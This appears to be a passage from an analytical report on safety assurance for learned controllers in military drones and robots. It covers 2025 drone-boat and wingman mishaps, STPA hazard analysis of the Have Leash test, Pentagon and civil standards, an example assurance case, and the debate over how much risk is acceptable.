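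Auto GCAS has an advantage over MCAS because a false activation usually sends the jet upwards, where there is more room, whereas a false activation of MCAS pushed an airliner towards the ground. A pull-up at the wrong moment can still be dangerous in formation or under fire. Engineers choosing a backup manoeuvre should consider what it would do if it activated without an emergency.

### Smaller accidents with uncrewed machines

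Most accounts of accidents with autonomous military machines come from journalists rather than official reports. Reuters described two mishaps in the US Navy's trials of drone boats in 2025, and The Wall Street Journal described a third. Forbes reported an injury caused by the V-BAT, a small aircraft that takes off and lands on its tail. The Air Force itself, however, announced the damage to its XQ-58A.

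| Accident | What happened | Reported cause | Part played by learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| XQ-58A drone wingman, October 2019 | It was damaged on landing after a 90-minute flight | High surface wind and a fault in its temporary recovery system | None reported |
| Drone boats off California, May 2025 | More than a dozen rejected their commands and stopped in the water | Software | Unknown |
| Drone boat under tow, mid-2025 | It suddenly accelerated, capsized the boat towing it and threw the captain into the sea | Software failures and human error | Unknown |
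| Two drone boats, July 2025 | One stalled, and the other struck its side and vaulted over it | Software failures and human error | Unknown |
| V-BAT, reported in 2025 | It seriously injured a service member's fingers during a test | No official report published | Unknown |

The boat collision in July is another example of why stopping is not always safe. A boat that stops when it loses its instructions can be hit by another moving at speed. A safety filter on the stalled boat could not have prevented the collision, because that boat had no power to move out of the way. The moving boat needed to detect the stalled one and turn.

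Reuters attributed the drone-boat mishaps partly to poor communication between the boats' own control systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The wingman programme also combines aircraft and mission software from different companies, through a standard interface that the government owns. Such an interface makes it easier to replace one supplier's software with another's, but each company may assume that the other is checking a command.

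### Missing failures and unknown hours

The Air Force Safety Center (2026) publishes both accident counts and flight hours for crewed aircraft, and its yearly rates for destroyed aircraft range from 0.42 to 1.48 per 100,000 flight hours. News reports cover the drone wingmen's accidents but not their flight hours, so any rate that an outsider calculates for them depends on a guess. If the YFQ-42A's 43 flights with the new autopilot lasted two hours each, one loss would amount to about 1,160 per 100,000 hours, almost 800 times the highest of the Air Force's yearly rates. A different guess about the length of the flights would change that result, and the comparison is unfair to a prototype.

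When a machine is lost in war, the evidence of why it failed is usually lost with it. Suppose that 75 of 100 self-steering drones hit their targets and nobody recovers the rest. Jamming, gunfire, flat batteries or steering faults could explain the 25 misses, so the rate of steering faults could be anything from zero to 25 per cent. Soldiers have no time to investigate, and a company that wants further orders has little reason to publish its estimate. Some of the remaining evidence is kept secret, sometimes for good reason, because a published list of the conditions in which a drone loses its target would help the enemy.

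Systems in service face opponents who are trying to win and who learn, which laboratories have struggled to reproduce. In Ukraine, drones meet smoke, camouflage, nets and decoys. Their hit rates therefore go out of date quickly. A rate measured in spring may mean little by autumn, once the other side has changed its tactics and the supplier has changed the software.

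## Hazard analysis, standards and the assurance case

In a hazard analysis, engineers study a design, often before it is built, to find possible failures that are missing from service records and accident reports because they haven't happened yet. They list the ways the machine could become dangerous and write a requirement to prevent each one. An assurance case then combines this analysis with proofs, simulations and tests to support a single stated claim about the machine.

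### From accident to requirement

Older methods of hazard analysis mostly trace accidents to broken parts, so they miss accidents such as those of the 737 MAX, in which a sensor gave false readings but MCAS itself worked as its designers intended. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe commands whether or not anything has broken. It relies on her accident model, STAMP, which treats an accident as a failure to keep a system under control.

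Hobbs and colleagues applied STPA to Have Leash, the proposed flight test in which a neural network flies a wingman into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. A barrier filter checks the network's commands to prevent a collision and keep the wingman inside the test range. The test aircraft also has an envelope monitor, which hands control to an onboard safety pilot if a quantity such as speed or load factor passes a set limit. According to the paper, nobody had previously applied STPA to a neural network with a safety filter.

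The analysis has six steps:

1. List the accidents that nobody will accept. Have Leash has five: death or injury, damage on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and a failed mission.
2. List the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to those accidents. There are six, including too little separation from other aircraft or terrain, loss of control, and an excessively aggressive manoeuvre.
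3. Turn each hazard into a constraint, such as keeping the minimum separation.
4. Draw a diagram of every controller and every signal between them.
5. For each signal, ask when it would be dangerous. A command can be wrong for the situation, missing, badly timed, or too long or short. Each dangerous case is called an unsafe control action.
6. Work out what could cause each unsafe control action, and write a requirement to prevent it.

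The table shows four of the resulting entries.

| Unsafe control action | Hazard | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network commands a manoeuvre that takes the wingman too close to the leader | Too little separation | The network's training ignored safety limits | Train the network with penalties for breaking limits, behind a filter, or both |
| The filter commands a manoeuvre that takes the wingman too close to the leader | Too little separation | A position report is wrong | The filter checks its inputs against recent history and the aircraft's limits, and warns the pilot if they are implausible |
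| The filter commands a manoeuvre outside the envelope monitor's limits | An aggressive manoeuvre, or a test cut short | The aircraft is in a state that the filter's designers did not plan for | The filter must provide its protection within the monitor's limits |
| The envelope monitor hands control to the pilot when no limit has been broken | A test cut short | Noisy measurements close to a limit | The network and the filter stay within the limits even with noise |

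### When a safety layer causes the danger

Three of these four entries concern the safety layers. A wrong position report can mislead the filter, just as a false satellite signal can. The required plausibility check would catch a leader that appears to jump a kilometre sideways, but it would probably miss a slow false drift.

If one of the wingman's own sensors is faulty, Hobbs and colleagues rely on the safety pilot, who can compare the instruments with the view outside. This is a good solution for a flight test, but an operational wingman would have nobody aboard, so its designers would need another independent source of information to check the sensors against.

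The filter and the envelope monitor can also conflict when both work correctly. Suppose the monitor trips at 4 g, and the filter plans to use all 4 g to avoid the leader. In the Guardrails flights, the measured load on the X-62A overshot the commanded limit by fractions of a g. A similar overshoot would trip the monitor during the avoidance manoeuvre and give the pilot control of an aircraft about to hit the leader.

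Engineers can avoid this by having the filter plan for a gentler turn and start it earlier. In a level turn at n g, the sideways acceleration is g√(n² − 1). A wingman closing sideways on its leader at 50 metres per second needs about 33 metres to stop closing in a 4 g turn, and 38 metres in a 3.5 g turn. A margin of half a g adds only about five metres in this example, but the two layers' designers have to agree on it beforehand. Hobbs and colleagues list the size of this margin as a question for later design work.

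Some causes are mundane, such as a filter that sends a speed in feet per second to a component that expects knots. A command of 500 feet per second, which is about 296 knots, would then make the aircraft try to fly at 500 knots. Neither a proof about the filter nor a test of the network alone would reveal this error, because it occurs in the connection between two components.

The analysis also changed the design. Drawing the signals showed that the pilot and test engineer needed more feedback from the network and the filter. The team realised that someone might change the boundary of the test range during a flight when the wingman was too close to the new boundary to avoid crossing it. They decided that the pilot's interface should check for this before sending the new boundary to the filter. A similar check warns the crew if they are about to switch the filter back on when the aircraft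 has already broken a limit.

### What hazard analysis leaves open

STPA gives no probabilities. The Have Leash tables do not indicate whether a false position report would occur once in ten flights or once in a million, so they cannot show that one design is ten times safer than another. Many of the requirements also depend on the word "reasonable", as in a reasonable tolerance for delays. Hobbs and colleagues leave engineers to set the acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms during design.

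Leveson defends the lack of probabilities, arguing that calculated probabilities are often a poor way to describe risk in complex systems, especially when design errors and human decisions cause the accidents. This is a fair objection to invented numbers, but an official deciding whether 500 jets may fly over a town still needs an estimate of how often they will crash, and has to get it from tests and service data.

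Nobody can prove that the list of hazards is complete. The Have Leash test was planned for daylight and good weather, with two aircraft and no adversary. The paper lists a malicious actor gaining control of the aircraft as a possible contributor to all six hazards, but it assumes an uncontested environment for the test. An analysis for combat would need to treat the enemy as another controller in the diagram that deliberately sends false signals.

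Writing a requirement does not show that the finished aircraft meets it. A hazard analysis of the YFQ-42A could easily have listed an autopilot using the wrong centre of gravity as a hazard, but this would have prevented the crash only if someone had then found the error in the software.

### US military safety rules

Unlike STPA, the Pentagon's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, ranks each hazard by severity and probability. The higher the combined risk, the more senior the official who must accept it. A hazard is "catastrophic" if it could kill someone or cause a loss of $10 million or more. A loss of less than $100,000 is "negligible".

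Engineers can seldom give a meaningful failure rate for software, so the standard replaces probability with the amount of control the program has. Software that can cause a catastrophe before anyone has time to intervene needs the strictest treatment, which includes design and code analysis and extensive safety testing. This treatment works well for a hand-written filter but poorly for a neural network, because the network's code is short and ordinary and its behaviour depends on thousands of trained numbers.

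If an independent filter can stop any dangerous command, engineers can argue that the network can no longer cause the hazard by itself and so needs less scrutiny. The argument fails if a single false sensor reading can make the network issue a dangerous command and also make the filter let it through.

Airworthiness is a separate approval that the aircraft is fit to fly. US military authorities use a handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, with criteria for structures, flight controls, software and many other areas. Each programme selects the criteria that apply to its aircraft. The handbook dates from 2014 and does not provide a method for certifying a learned controller. The commandant of the Test Pilot School made the same point about the X-62A.

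MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a newer rule, in effect since 8 September 2026, requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. The rule would apply to a safety filter that a programmer wrote with an AI tool, but it is much less useful for a learned controller, because a reviewer cannot interpret the controller's weights.

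### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, is the best-known American policy on autonomous weapons, but it contains little about safe movement. It mainly aims to prevent unintended engagements, in which a weapon attacks something its operators did not intend to attack, and it excludes unarmed platforms. It therefore covers a robot dog armed with a rifle but not one that carries only a camera, even if that robot could injure a soldier by falling on them.

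Tests of an armed system must provide confidence that it works "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The armed services must also design AI-enabled systems to resist spoofing and other attacks, and must test changes made after the first operational tests. Most laboratories publish results from tests in which nobody attacks the robot, and such evidence alone would not satisfy these rules. But the main text does not specify how many attacks a system must survive or how strong they must be.

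Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before service. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, are exempt from this review. A wingman could therefore use a learned controller for all its manoeuvres and still be exempt if a person chose its targets. The ordinary testing rules would still apply.

The 2023 version of the directive replaced one from 2012. Breaking Defense reported that it grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits on development. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the department until 3 September to issue another update and ordered annual reviews. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle.

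In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and urged the department to tighten its definitions. No new text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can check.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed of adoption first. This describes the emphasis accurately, but the White House also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines reliability as performing without failure under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. A learned controller could therefore be reliable on a test range and still not be robust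 against an enemy. The White House also ordered standard test methods for AI within 120 days, which could turn the two definitions into measurable requirements.

### Who does the testing

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that removed about half the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent test office. Directive 3000.09, written before the cuts, makes the office responsible for approving operational test plans for major weapons, judging whether tests have included realistic enemy action, and setting standards for collecting data once a weapon is in service. With fewer people, the office has to supervise fewer programmes or examine each one less closely.

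In autumn 2026, the Pentagon also reorganised its work on uncrewed systems. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a new portfolio office is responsible for developing the technology and testing it during development. A joint task force handles operational testing, training and deployment. Project Agincourt aims to turn this arrangement into an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

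A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own authority over operational tests, though National Law Review cautions that the final law may not include it. Specialised testers could learn faster than a general office because they would see the same faults in many kinds of drone. But a task force that must both test drones and deploy them quickly has a reason to settle for little evidence, so an independent office should at least see the raw results, including the failures.

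### Civil standards

Civil regulators have the same basic problem. Engineers normally certify aircraft software by tracing each requirement to the code that implements it, but no part of a neural network corresponds to a requirement such as "pull up before the floor".

ASTM F3269, a practice for run time assurance, is the standard that best fits the designs described so far. ASTM International, a private standards body, first published it for drones in 2017 and widened it to other aircraft in 2021. It provides a structure for the safety argument, but developers still have to choose the limits, prove that the recovery works and show that the sensors are good enough.

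SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. Early drafts concentrated on networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they fly. These drafts would not have covered NASA's F-15, whose networks adapted in flight.

In guidance published in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked developers to define the operating conditions and show that the training data covers them. EASA left reinforcement learning, the method behind most of the controllers described here, for later work. A policy trained this way has no fixed data set to check, because it produces its own data by acting in a simulator. A regulator would instead have to examine the simulator, the reward and the range of domain randomisation. EASA opened a consultation on its first detailed AI rules in November 2025.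 Its rules do not bind military aircraft, although armed forces often borrow civil methods.

In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that must actively balance, including legged ones. Existing robot standards mostly assume that cutting the power is a safe way to stop, but a robot that must balance can fall when it loses power. The draft concerns factories, so even a finished version would not cover a legged robot crossing rubble in combat.

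A military developer can therefore use a sound structure for the safety filter and good general rules for ranking hazards. But none of the standards described here gives a complete, accepted way to certify a policy trained by reinforcement learning to control a machine under enemy attack.

### An assurance case for an altitude floor

An assurance case starts with a claim and the operating conditions in which it should hold. Suppose the claim is that a learned agent will not fly a jet below a set altitude. The operating conditions are an undamaged jet, speeds of 150 to 300 metres per second, dives of up to 30 degrees, and an enemy who may interfere with navigation signals. The table gives an argument for the claim, using the kinds of evidence described in earlier sections.

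| Step in the argument | Evidence | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| The filter's rule keeps a mathematical model of the jet above the floor | Proof | Strong |
| The real jet pulls out at least as well as the model | Simulation and flight tests | Good for shallow dives, thin for steep ones |
| The filter's program is correct and on time, and nothing can bypass it | Code review, timing tests and security tests | Good if the filter has its own computer |
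| The filter works with this agent in control | Simulation with agents trained to break the limit, then flight tests | Fair, because the published X-62A tests of the filter used a human pilot |
| **The filter's measurements stay accurate enough when an enemy interferes (the weakest step)** | Attack tests and independent sensors | Weak |
| The jets in service continue to meet the conditions assumed above | Service data | Little so far, because Auto GCAS has protected human pilots |

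Hazard analysis helps engineers find objections to each step of an assurance case. For example, the confusion between knots and feet per second is an objection to the claim that the filter's program is correct. Engineers have to answer it with evidence, such as a test that sends known speeds through the finished connection. Hobbs and colleagues planned to use their results in an assurance case.

The step about measurements is the weakest because more testing of the same kind cannot fix it. Engineers can fly steeper dives and put a learned agent behind the filter, but these tests cannot sample the false signals an enemy will choose in the future, and no fixed error margin covers all of them. An independent radar altimeter would make the step much stronger.

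The weakest step deserves most of the effort, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose engineers are 80 per cent confident in the step about measurements and 99 per cent confident in each of the other five. Their confidence that all six hold must then be between 75 per cent, which is 100 minus the sum of the doubts, and 80 per cent. Raising confidence in each of the other five steps to 99.9 per cent lifts the lower bound only to 79.5 per cent, while raising confidence in the step about measurements to 95 per cent lifts it to 90. These percentages express judgement and are not measured failure rates.

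Engineers could make an assurance case look stronger by leaving enemy action out of its stated operating conditions. The weakest step in the argument would then be easy to support, but the claim would no longer apply to combat. Readers should therefore check the operating conditions before the evidence.

People can also write an assurance case to defend a decision they have already made. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official inquiry found it full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". One remedy is to have a separate team look for steps in the argument that fail, much as ETH Zurich trained an attacker to topple its own robot.

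### How much risk is acceptable

Even with a perfect assurance case, someone must decide how much risk is acceptable. One view is that uncrewed, expendable machines in war need less assurance than crewed aircraft. The strongest argument for this view is that if no robot is available to look into a trench, a soldier may have to, so a year of extra testing could lead to more deaths than the faults it would find.

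Pentagon policy increasingly treats delay as a danger. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo on systems that defend against drones. Under the memo, commanders must weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using a system, and officials can grant interim approval if tests suggest the risk is low or manageable. The memo does not specifically cover learned controllers, but the same reasoning could easily apply to them. Vincent writes that the mission of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command includes "winning the cost exchange". In practice, this favours machines cheap enough to lose in large numbers.

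The argument from cost can justify less testing for a cheap uncrewed aircraft, but not for an expensive one. Suppose a reconnaissance drone costs 2,000 dollars and control faults destroy it on one flight in 20. If 5 million dollars of testing reduces the losses to one flight in 100, it saves an average of 80 dollars a flight and takes 62,500 flights to pay for itself. For an uncrewed wingman that costs 20 million dollars, the same improvement saves 800,000 dollars a flight, and the testing pays for itself by the seventh flight.

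These sums include only the machine. Opponents of lower assurance point out that people on the ground face the same danger whether or not a pilot is aboard. A three-tonne aircraft that crashes at 200 metres per second releases about 60 megajoules, as much energy as 14 kilograms of TNT, before its fuel burns. Wingmen also fly close to crewed jets, and robot dogs walk among the soldiers they support. Removing the pilot makes the remaining risks harder to control in one respect, because the pilot is the last safety layer in the Have Leash design.

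An enemy may also take over a machine and turn it on its owners. The flaws in Unitree's robots meant that one compromised machine could infect others nearby. Low prices make this problem worse, because an army that buys thousands of identical robots may give an attacker thousands of weapons. The White House memorandum requires the government to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or secretly modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on, and it makes no exception for cheap machines.

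MIL-STD-882E already allows a compromise, because it rates the loss of a 2,000-dollar drone as negligible but a death caused by the same drone as catastrophic. An army could therefore accept frequent crashes over an empty range or a battlefield without friendly troops, and demand much stronger evidence before the drone flies over its own soldiers or a town. This seems more sensible than a single standard for all uncrewed systems. But it depends on commanders knowing where people are and on the drone staying where they send it, so the filter that keeps a cheap drone inside its boundary may need more assurance than the controller that flies it.

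The two sides also have to settle what happens after retraining. Under the counter-drone memo, the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The official announcement, published in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, adds that the memo does not authorise compromising the safety of the public or service members. If a similar rule covered learned controllers, someone would have to decide whether new network weights are a material change. They should count as one until tests show otherwise, because retraining can remove one weakness and create another, as it did in the ETH Zurich experiments.

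Governments disagree about writing such demands into international rules. Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, citing The Washington Post, reports that American and Russian delegates had several provisions removed from a United Nations draft on autonomous weapons in September 2026, including one that would have required AI systems to act predictably and reliably. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch warned that weaker rules could mean more civilian casualties and less accountability. The White House had demanded reliability of its own forces three months earlier, so the American position is not necessarily a rejection of it. But without an international requirement, each government can decide how much evidence of reliability is enough, and people near the machines may never see that evidence.
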